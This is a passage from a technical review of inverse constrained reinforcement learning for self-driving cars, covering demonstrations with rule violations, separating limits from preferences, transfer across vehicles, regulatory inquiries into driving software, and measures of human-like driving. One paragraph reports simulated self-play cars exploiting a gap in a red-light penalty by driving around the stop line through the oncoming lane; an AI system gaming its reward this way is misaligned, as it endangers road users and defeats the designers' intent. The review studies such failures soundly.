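Liu and colleagues tested the effect of rule-breaking in their benchmark with a simulated expert and the simulated two-legged running robot that must not go more than three units backwards. They created violations by making the expert take random actions while they recorded it. They prepared three sets of demonstrations, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of the trajectories contained at least one forbidden step.

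As the share of rule-breaking demonstrations rose, the trained policies broke the rule much more often and earned less reward without breaking it. The adversarial method (GACL) and the binary classifier were affected most. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

That ranking partly reflects where each method started. With clean demonstrations, GACL and the variational method never broke this robot's rule in testing, whereas the maximum-entropy method broke it in 40% of runs and the classifier in 47%. GACL's results therefore had much more room to get worse, and a method whose results change little with worse data isn't necessarily the better choice.

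Random violations are also easier to handle than human ones. A random action can break the constraint whether or not the robot gains by it, but drivers tailgate mainly where it saves them time. Their violations therefore resemble the behaviour of an unconstrained policy, which an inference method uses as its example of driving without the constraint. Human violations also cluster. If most drivers in the left lane speed, a method could easily infer that the left lane has a higher limit.

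Removing violations from the data can also remove the most useful driving. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya argue in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) that emergency braking should stay in the data even when the driver breaks a limit, because an automated car will meet the same emergencies.

The experiment used a toy car on a closed track, with 1,000 drives by a simulated expert. In some drives, a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk just ahead of the car, and the expert brakes at a constant rate that the simulator picks at random. The braking is sometimes too weak to stop the car in time, and the expert hits the pedestrian in 18% of test runs.

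The researchers wrote two constraints by hand. One caps the car's total acceleration, including braking, in the middle of the range of the expert's braking rates. The other requires the car to brake hard enough to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. For a car at speed $v$ with a free distance $d$, that means a deceleration of at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

If the pedestrian appears late, $d$ is small and the required braking exceeds the cap, so no policy can satisfy both constraints. Standard training with equal penalties then produces a policy that breaks both. Andrews and colleagues kept the penalty weight for the pedestrian constraint at 15 and reduced the weight for the acceleration cap from 5 to about 0.3 over 15 rounds. They prove that, in the convex case, training with such weights satisfies the important constraint first, then breaks the other as little as possible, and only then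 imitates the expert. A neural network doesn't meet the convexity condition, so the toy car experiment tests whether the approach still works.

With this priority, the trained policy hit no pedestrians in 2,000 test runs. With equal penalties it hit them in 14% of runs, and with only the acceleration cap in 31%. The policy with only the cap did worse than the expert it learned from because it couldn't brake hard enough. These results show that a policy can be safer than its demonstrators when engineers supply the right limit, but not that a method could have inferred that limit from an expert who hits a pedestrian in nearly one run in five.

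### Separating one kind of driver from another

Drivers also differ without breaking any rule. A lorry driver and a commuter who is late for work leave different gaps to the vehicle ahead, so a single limit for both will be too loose for one or too strict for the other.

*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao et al., 2023) infers a separate constraint for each type of driver. The demonstrations are unlabelled, so the method first uses a density model to sort trajectories into types by which states and actions are common in each. It then infers the constraints and trains a policy that takes the type as an input. An extra training term rewards behaviour that differs recognisably between types. In tests with simulated experts in grid worlds and robot tasks, the method recovered constraints better than methods that assume a single expert.

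On a motorway, such a method might separate tailgaters from cautious drivers. It would correctly infer that the tailgaters observe almost no minimum gap, but an engineer would still have to choose which group the car should imitate. The separation is still useful because the limit inferred for the cautious group no longer has to allow for the tailgaters' short gaps. Sorting the drivers could be difficult because the average highD vehicle is in view for only 15 seconds, and in that time a patient driver who is about to overtake can look much like a habitual tailgater.

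Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, make the opposite assumption, that everyone shares the same hard constraints and differs only in what they want. Their model of a trajectory $\tau$ is a mixture of maximum-entropy drivers:

$$p(\tau\mid C)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z_k(C)}$$

Here $m_k$ is the share of drivers of type $k$, $R_k$ is that type's own reward, and $Z_k(C)$ makes the type's probabilities sum to 1. The indicator for the constraint set $C$ is the same for all types. The algorithm repeats three steps:

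1. Estimate how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type.
2. Update each type's share and reward, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Forbid the unvisited state whose prohibition most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations, and continue until the increase falls below a threshold.

The four-gap example shows why separate rewards could help. Suppose five hurried drivers have the usual rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, five relaxed drivers have the reverse, and none of the ten keeps a 10-metre gap. With no prohibition, the hurried drivers would choose that gap 64% of the time and the relaxed drivers only 3%, so the hurried drivers' choices are much stronger evidence that it is forbidden. If each driver is modelled with the right reward, forbidding 10 metres makes the ten choices about 200 times as likely.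 A single model with the average reward gives all four gaps the same reward, and forbidding 10 metres then makes the choices only about 18 times as likely.

The experiment used a small grid with two simulated experts, one that preferred to walk on grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter the water. From ten trajectories of each expert, the algorithm identified the water as forbidden, but it also banned some ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. In a comparison on a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error in the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the feasibility-function method as Malik, Anwar and colleagues published it in 2021.

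Modelling two types explains very little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues reran their algorithm with a single type on 50 sets of mixed demonstrations, the average error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 with two types. The standard deviation was above 0.03 in both cases. The lead over the older methods probably comes from another part of the procedure, such as learning the reward from the demonstrations.

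The method also can't handle rule-breaking, because it can ban only states that no expert visited. One speeding driver would therefore remove the speed limit for every type. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of a speed limit that drivers occasionally exceed. The number of types must also be set in advance, which is easy with two simulated experts and much harder with 110,000 vehicles.

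### When people trade rules against goals

The same person may obey a limit on one trip and break it on another. Glazier and colleagues give the example of someone who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency (*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, 2021). They learn soft constraints as penalties. According to Liu and colleagues, they use a logistic distribution to represent a constraint's uncertainty.

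Their agent decides when to break a rule using multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of choice. In this model, a person's attention moves between considerations, here the goal and the constraints, and each option gains or loses support depending on where the attention is. In a simplified version, a driver's attention might be on arriving early 60% of the time and on the speed limit 40% of the time, and the driver speeds if it is on arriving early in at least two of three moments. This driver speeds on about 65% of trips. A policy that maximises a fixed weighted sum with the same weights would always speed.

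Glazier and colleagues tested the agent in grid worlds, where it balanced path length, reward and violations. For driving, such a model would explain occasional speeding better than a limit that drivers either accept or don't. But it would need data on what was at stake for each driver, which aerial recordings don't provide. If one driver sped to reach a hospital, a method trained on those recordings would learn a small chance of speeding for no reason on ordinary trips.

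### Should the car follow the law or the traffic?

If the recorded drivers speed, an engineer who wants a human-like car has to decide whether to copy them. The best argument for copying them is that a car that moves differently from the surrounding traffic creates its own risks. Suppose traffic in the next lane moves at 120 km/h with two-second spacing. If the ego vehicle keeps to a limit of 100 km/h, another car overtakes it every 12 seconds, and each one may cut in. If it drives at 115 km/h, a car overtakes it every 48 seconds. In 2014, Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when the surrounding traffic was speeding, because driving more slowly could be dangerous.

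Custom can also fill in what the law leaves open, such as how much room to give a merging car. Sometimes a sensible driver has to break a rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, because a car that stayed behind it would block the road.

Braking physics supports the case for following the law. If two cars side by side brake equally hard at the same moment, one from 100 km/h and the other from 110, the faster car is still doing 46 km/h when it reaches the point where the slower one stops. Drivers who speed mostly don't experience this because emergencies are rare. That many people speed without crashing is therefore weak evidence that speeding is safe. A speed limit may also protect people who have no say in how fast drivers customarily go, such as children near a school.

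A driver who speeds decides for one car and can be fined for it, but a company that trains speeding into its software decides for every car it sells. Those cars then join the traffic that the next recording captures. If each generation of cars matches the traffic, nothing brings the average speed back down.

It seems better to take constraints for posted speed limits, red lights and stop signs from the law, since inferring them from drivers can at best recover what an engineer could have looked up. Human driving is more informative about gaps in a merge, where no exact rule exists.

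Engineers could combine the two by writing the speed limit and a minimum time gap into the planner and using ICRL only to learn stricter limits, such as driving more slowly in dense traffic. The car would then not learn to speed, no matter how many of the recorded drivers did.

A maximum-entropy model assigns zero probability to any drive that breaks a fixed constraint, so if the speed limit is a fixed constraint, drives that exceed it can't stay in the demonstrations unchanged. Going by the British figures, removing those drives entirely would discard nearly half the cars on a free-flowing motorway. The remaining drivers would probably be more cautious in other ways too, which would lengthen the learned following distance. Removing only the seconds above the limit keeps more data, but may cut the end of an overtaking manoeuvre and leave its beginning.

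Hand-written and learned limits can also conflict. If another car cuts in, restoring the legal gap may require harder braking than the learned limits allow. Andrews and colleagues' ranking of constraints would suit this situation, with the legal gap ranked above comfort.

### What regulators have done about driving software

Regulators have already responded to cars on the road whose software broke traffic law. No public evidence links Tesla's or Waymo's systems to ICRL, so these cases are relevant to whether a car should follow the law or customary driving, but they are not evidence of how well constraint inference works.

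Tesla deliberately copied a common human habit by letting its driving software roll through all-way stops. The software could do this at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had limits of 30 mph or less. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update, although it knew of no crashes. A method that learned from human drivers might well have inferred the kind of rule the regulator rejected, one that allows rolling stops at empty junctions.

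On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a larger inquiry covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reportedly broke traffic laws, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Most reports concern cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

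Few human drivers do these things habitually. Some of the complaints describe software that failed to recognise the state of a traffic light, which suggests a fault in perception more than bad examples. The system under inquiry also requires an attentive driver, and NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning to step in. The inquiry is therefore poor evidence that copying people leads to violations, but it does show that software remains subject to scrutiny under traffic law even when a human supervises it.

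The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, and Carrier Management (2025) reported that a recall could follow if NHTSA found a safety risk. NHTSA asked Tesla for data on 3 December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a standing order and four media reports. In January, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand and asked for more time, according to an extension notice from NHTSA (2026). In a later notice, NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for the detailed incident files to 9 March 2026.

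CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* listed the red-light inquiry as still active. The article reported on a separate case, about crashes in glare and other poor visibility, which NHTSA has moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. As of early December 2026, no finding, upgrade or recall from the red-light inquiry is publicly known.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, no crashes and an estimated fleet of 1,000 vehicles. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, the regulator has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation. Lambert also notes that videos from the robotaxi launch in June 2025 had already shown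 cars exceeding the limit.

Writing down a fixed limit doesn't guarantee that a car will obey it, because the car must also recognise when the limit applies. US law on stopped school buses is clear, yet Waymo's robotaxis passed them illegally, and reports of this continued after the company changed its software. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), regulators are investigating whether the fix worked, in a case covering nearly 2,900 vehicles.

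## Can a limit be told apart from a preference, and does it carry over to other roads?

If nobody in a recording tailgates, a rule may forbid it, or drivers may dislike it. In the four-gap example, gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and none of the ten drivers keeps a 10-metre gap. This suggests a ban only because the engineer assumes that the shortest gap scores highest. Suppose drivers dislike being that close enough to take 6 points off. The 10-metre gap then scores −3, and drivers choose it on only 0.4% of trips even though nothing forbids it. The ten recorded drives are only about 4% less likely under this explanation than under a ban.

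It takes many drives to tell a ban from a dislike. About 670 drives, none of them at 10 metres, would make the data 20 times as likely under a ban as under a dislike. If the dislike lowered the reward to −10, it would take more than 700,000 drives, over six times the number of vehicles in highD.

The two explanations lead to very different predictions when the value of a shorter trip changes. The table multiplies that value and keeps the dislike at 6 points.

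| Value of saving time | 10 m gap if drivers dislike it | 10 m gap if a rule forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.4% | 0% |
| 2 times | 1.6% | 0% |
| 4 times | 12% | 0% |
| 6 times | 50% | 0% |
| 8 times | 88% | 0% |

If an engineer mistakes a preference for a longer following distance for a limit, the car will keep that distance however urgent the trip. The car will tailgate when its passenger is late if a limit on following distance is treated as a preference.

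### Why most methods take the reward as known

Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that several combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so most ICRL methods fix the reward and infer only the constraint. Scobee and Sastry also appeal to simplicity, because a simple reward with a few hard limits often describes behaviour more compactly than a complicated reward does. That argument is weaker for following distance, because a discomfort that grows steeply as the gap closes is also a simple explanation, and probably a realistic one.

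If the assumed reward leaves out something drivers care about, the method can turn a preference into a limit. Many drivers move to the right-hand lane well before their exit because they dislike last-minute lane changes. If the reward counts only travel time, the algorithm may infer that the left lane is forbidden near an exit, and the car will queue behind lorries for no reason. More generally, Yang and Sibai explain that when an expert departs from the assumed goal for reasons other than safety, the method marks the safe states the expert skipped as forbidden.

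If the reward includes too much caution, the algorithm can miss a real limit. Suppose a rule forbids the 10-metre gap, but the engineer has already given that gap a reward of −3. Adding the ban then reduces the KL divergence by only 0.0045, far below the greedy algorithm's threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm never finds the ban. If a taxi company later uses the same constraints with a reward that gives time six times the weight, its cars will tailgate on half their trips.

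Human demonstrations add another source of error, because people don't maximise reward perfectly. In one experiment from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. The error in the inferred obstacle was larger than in any of the paper's other experiments, because the method could wrongly classify a trajectory as unsafe when it was safe and better than the one a person drove.

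Even recent work mostly assumes that the reward is known. Zhang and colleagues do so in their main method and treat an unknown reward only in an appendix.

### Learning from drivers with different goals

The table above suggests a remedy: watching people whose goals differ. If neither hurried nor relaxed drivers ever keep a 10-metre gap, dislike becomes a less plausible explanation. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on this idea. The method takes demonstrations of several tasks, each with its own known reward, and looks for one shared constraint. In each round, it trains a separate policy for every task under the current constraint, then chooses the constraint that gives these policies the highest total cost relative to the experts.

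The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with simulated experts that had to reach ten different places. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty, and the method had to infer where the walls were. A network trained on a single task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking their maximum, also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together recovered the walls approximately.

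Recovering a constraint exactly requires much more variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many different experts as there are pairs of state and action. Each expert must be optimal for its task, the constraint must restrict its behaviour, and that behaviour can't be a mixture of the other experts'. With 20 speeds, 20 distances and five levels of acceleration, that already means 2,000 experts. They regard exact recovery as too ambitious and prove a weaker guarantee. If the tasks are a random sample and there are enough of them, the learned constraint keeps a policy nearly as safe as the experts, on average over new tasks from the same source. The guarantee doesn't cover a constraint learned on motorways and used at a roundabout.

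A traffic recording contains many tasks, such as leaving the motorway or passing a lorry. But the method needs a reward for each task, so an engineer would still have to guess every driver's goal.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* removes that requirement. The method permits any policy whose average features are a mixture of the demonstrators'. Such a policy is safe if all the demonstrators were, by the convexity result that Baert and colleagues borrowed for their decision trees. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

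The method gets this guarantee by not trying to separate limits from preferences. If the features are the shares of trips at each gap, the method permits any mixture of the 20 and 30 metre gaps kept by the ten drivers in the example. It excludes 40 metres as well as 10 because no driver chose either. Adding relaxed drivers who keep 40 metres would add that gap to the permitted set. If the demonstrators are optimal for a wide enough range of rewards, the set eventually contains the best safe policy for any new reward from that range. Kim and colleagues object that until then the car can only recombine what others have done, which may work badly for a new task.

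Lindner and colleagues tested the method at a simulated four-way junction, with synthetic demonstrations optimised for different goals and driving styles. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. Every policy the optimiser found within the permitted set obeyed the true constraints. Sometimes it found no policy, and the car stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

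In one further test, the method learned from left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight on. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers, and the car then had to drive among very aggressive ones. The car stayed safe in both. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke limits on speed and following distance, and did so much more often when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues think this was because the learned penalties were no longer the right size for the new reward.

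### Can a reward do the work of a constraint?

Those results seem to count against learning a limit as part of the reward, but Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ICRL needs no special machinery. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ collects, and $\pi_E$ for the expert. Kim and colleagues' formulation for a single task has three nested searches, over the cost function $c$, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the policy:

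$$\max_{c}\,\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)$$

The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If multiplying any allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed one, the learned cost can absorb the multiplier:

$$\max_{c}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c)$$

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that it learns a correction to a known reward. The usual feasibility network doesn't meet the condition, because its output can't exceed 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use a network whose output has no upper bound and add a term that keeps its costs low on the expert's drives.

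Hugessen and colleagues compared the simplified method with maximum-entropy ICRL on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, using simulated experts and five random seeds. Their full version earned significantly more reward without violations on all four summary statistics, and broke the limits significantly less often on three of the four. They also changed the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which could explain part of the improvement, and results varied a lot between runs. They conclude that their approach is competitive, but not that it is always better.

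*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a driving test of the method in Duckietown, a set of miniature roads and robot cars. The demonstrations came from a steering program that knew the exact position of the lane, not from people. The method was given a reward for speed and had to learn the constraint of staying in the right-hand lane. On a large loop, its car spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as a car trained only for speed. Cars trained with a hand-designed reward, or with a reward learned from scratch, mostly kept to the lane but barely moved. A policy trained on a small simulated loop also completed a few turns on a physical copy of it. This shows that the policy can transfer to a physical robot, but nobody used the learned constraint to train a new policy on another road.

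Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that the correction takes fewer samples to learn. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is lower than the one for ICRL by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. They object to the correction because a change in rewards can outweigh a penalty but not a prohibition, which Liu and colleagues illustrate with two paths to a goal.

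Yue and colleagues compared a transferred correction with a transferred cost function in four small grids with simulated experts. In new versions of the grids, the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and random moves became twice as common. Policies trained with the transferred correction entered forbidden cells, whereas those trained with the transferred cost function learned to avoid them. The cost function's advantage is smaller for soft constraints. They acknowledge that transferring it then no longer guarantees safety, although it still withstands changes in the reward better than a correction does.

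Hugessen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They recommend using the learned function as a constraint in the new task and training a new multiplier, instead of adding the function to the reward unchanged. The multiplier has to change because it depends on the scale of the rewards, as the four-gap example showed. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that a shared penalty may not exist for two tasks with the same constraint.

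The simplified training therefore remains valid despite the objection, but engineers still have to choose a budget for the new task. A budget of zero is risky because matching the ten drives exactly requires assigning a small cost to a 20-metre gap, so a zero budget would ban the gap that most drivers chose.

### Two cars with different brakes

A learned limit can also change its meaning on another vehicle, because the states that make a crash unavoidable depend on the vehicle. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that ideal constraint inference forbids these states as well as those where failure has already happened, a result Yang and Sibai build on. An expert who never crashes avoids both kinds of state, so safe demonstrations can't show which kind the expert meant to avoid. The proof requires demonstrations that cover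 every state from which failure can still be avoided.

The states in which a crash is unavoidable depend on the vehicle. Suppose two cars approach a stationary queue and both brake immediately, one at 8 m/s² and the other at 5 m/s². A car travelling at speed $v$ with braking $b$ cannot avoid a crash if its distance to the queue is below $v^2/2b$.

| Speed | Strong brakes (8 m/s²) | Weak brakes (5 m/s²) |
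|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 6 m | 10 m |
| 72 km/h | 25 m | 40 m |
| 108 km/h | 56 m | 90 m |

A limit learned from a car with weak brakes could make a car with stronger brakes keep a distance of 90 metres at 108 km/h when 56 would be enough. Qadri and colleagues show that moving a constraint to a more agile vehicle generally causes this excess caution.

In the other direction, the outcome depends on how engineers impose the limit. A filter that checks only the current state would let the car with weak brakes drive at 108 km/h with 70 metres left, because that is more than 56 metres. Even braking as hard as it could from there, the car would hit the queue at about 51 km/h. A policy trained in a simulator with the car's own brakes can avoid this, because to stay out of the forbidden states it has to start braking at 90 metres, the distance this car needs to stop. Qadri and colleagues assume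 this kind of training in their analysis, and they warn that in other cases such training can make the policy more cautious than necessary.

They supported the theory with a simulated car-like robot driving around a circular obstacle. One version of the robot could change its speed and direction about twice as quickly as the other. For each version, they inferred a region from about 200 demonstrations by simulated experts. The region resembled the computed set of states where a crash was unavoidable, and was larger for the less agile robot. The match was imperfect because the demonstrations didn't cover the whole space.

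Human drivers don't always meet the theory's assumption that demonstrators stay safe even if everything around them goes as badly as possible. A driver who follows 0.9 seconds behind another car and takes a second to react can't avoid a collision if both cars brake equally hard. Many drivers in highD came that close at some point. A limit inferred from them partly reflects how hard they expected the car in front to brake, and that expectation may not hold on another road.

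Qadri and colleagues suggest learning limits from features that don't depend on the vehicle. For example, an algorithm could divide the distance to the queue by the car's stopping distance. Neither car can avoid a crash once this ratio falls below 1, so the same threshold would work for both. The researchers also propose collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only what all the inferred constraints forbid. This would still forbid states in which a crash has already happened, but it would allow many that are dangerous only for cars with weak brakes.

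*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to rewards, with a method that chooses which dynamics to demonstrate next. Earlier work had shown that rewards transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Choosing the dynamics this way requires significantly fewer demonstrations. Nobody has yet shown the same for driving constraints.

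### Traffic, weather and the vehicle ahead

A wet road lengthens stopping distance much as weaker brakes do. If rain reduces a car's braking from 8 to 5 m/s², its stopping distance from 108 km/h grows from 56 to 90 metres. A constraint learned on dry roads is therefore too loose on wet ones, just as a constraint learned from a car with stronger brakes is too loose for a car with weaker ones. A fixed distance can't account for this, and neither can a fixed time gap, which adjusts only for speed.

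Giving the network the weather as an input doesn't help if every recording comes from a dry day. In principle, engineers could use a braking formula to correct for the road surface and let the network learn the rest.

Traffic and vehicle type are easier to learn because the recordings contain them. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues score each planned trajectory together with a description of the scene, including the position, speed, orientation and size of surrounding vehicles, lane types and speed limits. A network with these inputs could learn a longer gap behind a lorry and a shorter one in a slow queue. But the researchers trained it to recognise when a vehicle collides, leaves the map or gets stuck, so their results don't show whether it learned either gap.

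Adding context also leaves less data for each situation. Ten ranges of speed, five levels of traffic, three lanes and two types of vehicle ahead make 300 combinations. The 110,000 vehicles in highD would give each combination about 370 if spread evenly, but in practice some would have very few. A limit can still be confused with a preference within each combination. Drivers may stay further behind a lorry because a shorter gap is dangerous, or because they want to see past it.

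### Tests on other roads

Yue and colleagues give a theoretical bound on how much performance a policy loses when it uses a learned cost function in a new environment:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\left\{\frac{d^2\sin^2\theta}{2},\;\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}\right\}$$

Here $d$ measures the error in the learned cost, and $\theta$ is an angle that measures how much the effects of actions differ between the two environments. The term $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss with the new reward in the old environment, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. If actions have the same effects in both environments, $\theta$ is zero and only the change in reward matters. The bound assumes a finite set of states, a hard constraint that is the same in both environments, and a policy that keeps visiting every permitted state. Nobody could calculate the bound for two motorways, because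 $d$ depends on the true constraint, which is unknown.

Direct tests are more practical. *ILCL* (2025), which learns logical rules about how events follow one another, uses a test that driving researchers could copy. It applies constraints learned in three tasks to 18 new, randomly generated environments and trains a new policy in each. It then runs each policy 1,000 times, from varied starting points or towards varied goals.

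Driving studies that use human demonstrations haven't gone this far. On two inD recordings of Aachen intersections, *DRIVE*'s planner exceeded the speed limit in 3.9% and 5.8% of cases, compared with 7.5% and 32.2% for beam search. The researchers specified that speed limit themselves, so the comparison tests the planners more than the learned constraint. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues used city intersections and congested highways, but they report the two separately and give no result for a constraint learned on one and applied to the other.

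No one appears to have learned a limit from human drivers in one highway dataset and tested it on another. Transferring a following distance from highD to exiD would be an easy first test, since both datasets come from German motorways and drivers keep similar time gaps in them. Transferring it from highD to the NGSIM freeways would be much harder, because traffic there is congested and far slower. A top speed shouldn't transfer unchanged, even if inferred perfectly, since a maximum that drivers keep to on an unrestricted German motorway may be illegal on the Hollywood Freeway.

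## Do learned constraints make a policy drive more like a person, and more safely?

People slow down on crowded roads and stay further back from trucks. Liu and colleagues argue that a car held to the same limits would drive more naturally. Other road users should then find it easier to predict, which should prevent crashes. *SPACeR* (2025), a study of policies that train against copies of themselves, warns that a policy trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

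The German insurers' measurements support the observation about trucks. Slow driving on a crowded road is weaker evidence of a limit, because a driver in a queue can't go faster than the car ahead.

The experiments haven't tested either example. The benchmark uses a simulated expert and sets the same limits regardless of traffic or the vehicle ahead. Gaurav and colleagues learned constraints from human drivers, but their constraint network can't distinguish trucks from cars.

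### Staying within a limit and driving like a person

Even a perfectly learned limit only rules out some behaviour. Suppose the true minimum time gap is 1 second, and 10% of drivers keep that gap while the rest keep gaps of 1.5 to 3 seconds. A car rewarded for short gaps will always keep exactly 1 second, so it will obey the limit but follow more closely than 90% of drivers.

The table compares several policies with these drivers. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average change in gap needed to turn the policy's distribution into the human one. The maximum-entropy policy selects from the same five gaps as the drivers, and its reward falls by one point for each extra half second.

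| Policy | Gap it keeps | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | always 0.5 s | 1.45 s |
| Limit of 1 s | always 1 s | 0.95 s |
| Limit of 1 s, maximum entropy | 1 s on 64% of trips, otherwise longer | 0.68 s |
| Limit of 2 s | always 2 s | 0.45 s |

The car drives more like a person with the true limit than with no limit. It drives even more like a person with a false limit of 2 seconds, even though 40% of the drivers break that limit. A good match with human driving is therefore poor evidence that a limit is correct.

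Shah and colleagues describe drivers as ranging from aggressive to cautious within shared limits. The limits alone don't determine where in that range a car should drive. Inference methods can still match the whole distribution by assigning small costs to permitted gaps, but the cost function then mixes preferences with limits.

A reward-maximising policy also exploits any gap in how engineers define a limit. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, penalised simulated cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. A learned constraint can have similar gaps wherever the demonstrations are sparse.

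Driving like a person also differs from driving predictably. A car that always keeps a 1-second gap drives unlike most people, but the driver behind can easily learn to predict it. A policy that picks a new gap every few seconds could match the human distribution of gaps perfectly and still be harder to predict than any single person, since most people don't change their preferred gap that often.

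### How researchers measure human-likeness

Some measures compare how often the policy and the people visit each state. Gaurav and colleagues divide speed and distance into a grid, count the visits to each cell, and compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of counts. For highD, the grid has steps of 1 m/s and about 2.5 metres. The measure ignores the order of events, so it gives the same result for a hundred drivers who each keep a different steady gap as for one car that wanders among all those gaps.

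Other measures compare a simulated drive with one recorded drive, moment by moment, and can use position, speed, acceleration or the gap to the car ahead. They do take order into account, but they penalise reasonable alternatives. For example, a car that sets off one second later than the recorded driver and then drives identically at 14 m/s stays 14 metres behind the recorded position for the rest of the trip.

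Researchers can also ask people to watch drives and say which ones a human drove, or which ones they would feel comfortable following. This comes closest to measuring what proponents mean by natural driving. None of the constraint-learning studies in the table reports such a test.

| Study | Demonstrations | What it measured | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav and colleagues | Human drivers, highD and exiD | States visited | Plots, no scores |
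| Liu and colleagues | Simulated expert in recorded highD traffic | Violations and reward | No comparison with people |
| Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues | Human drivers, inD and TrafficJams | Distance covered relative to the human | 85% without constraints, 87–88% with all three |
| *DRIVE* | Human drivers, inD | Difference in speed, acceleration and position | 4.3 m/s, 3.2 m/s² and 79 m |

Gaurav and colleagues got their numerical scores from small simulated tasks with simulated experts. In one grid, their method's distance from the expert was 0.36, compared with about 1.75 for both baselines. The distance rose from 0.45 when 10% of moves in the grid were random to 1.29 when 50% were. Motorway traffic is also unpredictable, so a method that matches the expert well in a predictable simulation may not do so on a motorway.

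*DRIVE* compares planners with human drivers most directly. The table shows the average differences it reports between four planners' drives and the human recordings, assuming the units are metres and seconds.

| Difference from the human | *DRIVE* | Maximum-entropy learning | Constrained policy optimisation | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4.3 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 4.6 m/s | 6.8 m/s |
| Acceleration | 3.2 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
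| Position | 79 m | 72 m | 84 m | 124 m |

The maximum-entropy planner came closer to the human speed and position than the paper's method did, although the paper says its method does best on every metric. Beam search, which the paper criticises for unnatural accelerations, came much closer to the human acceleration. The differences are also large. A position error of 79 metres is more than a quarter of the longest possible trip, since the drives last about 20 seconds and a car at the 50 km/h cap covers roughly 280 metres in that time.

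According to the settings in the paper's appendix, all four planners earn a bonus for moves that score well under the learned constraint, so comparing them can't show whether the constraint made any of them more human-like.

### Whether learned constraints prevent collisions

Collisions are easier to count, but few studies compare the same policy with and without a learned constraint. The table covers the studies that learned from human drivers and published a collision rate.

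| Study and data | Without the learned constraint | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues, inD | 29.6% | 22.9–24.6% |
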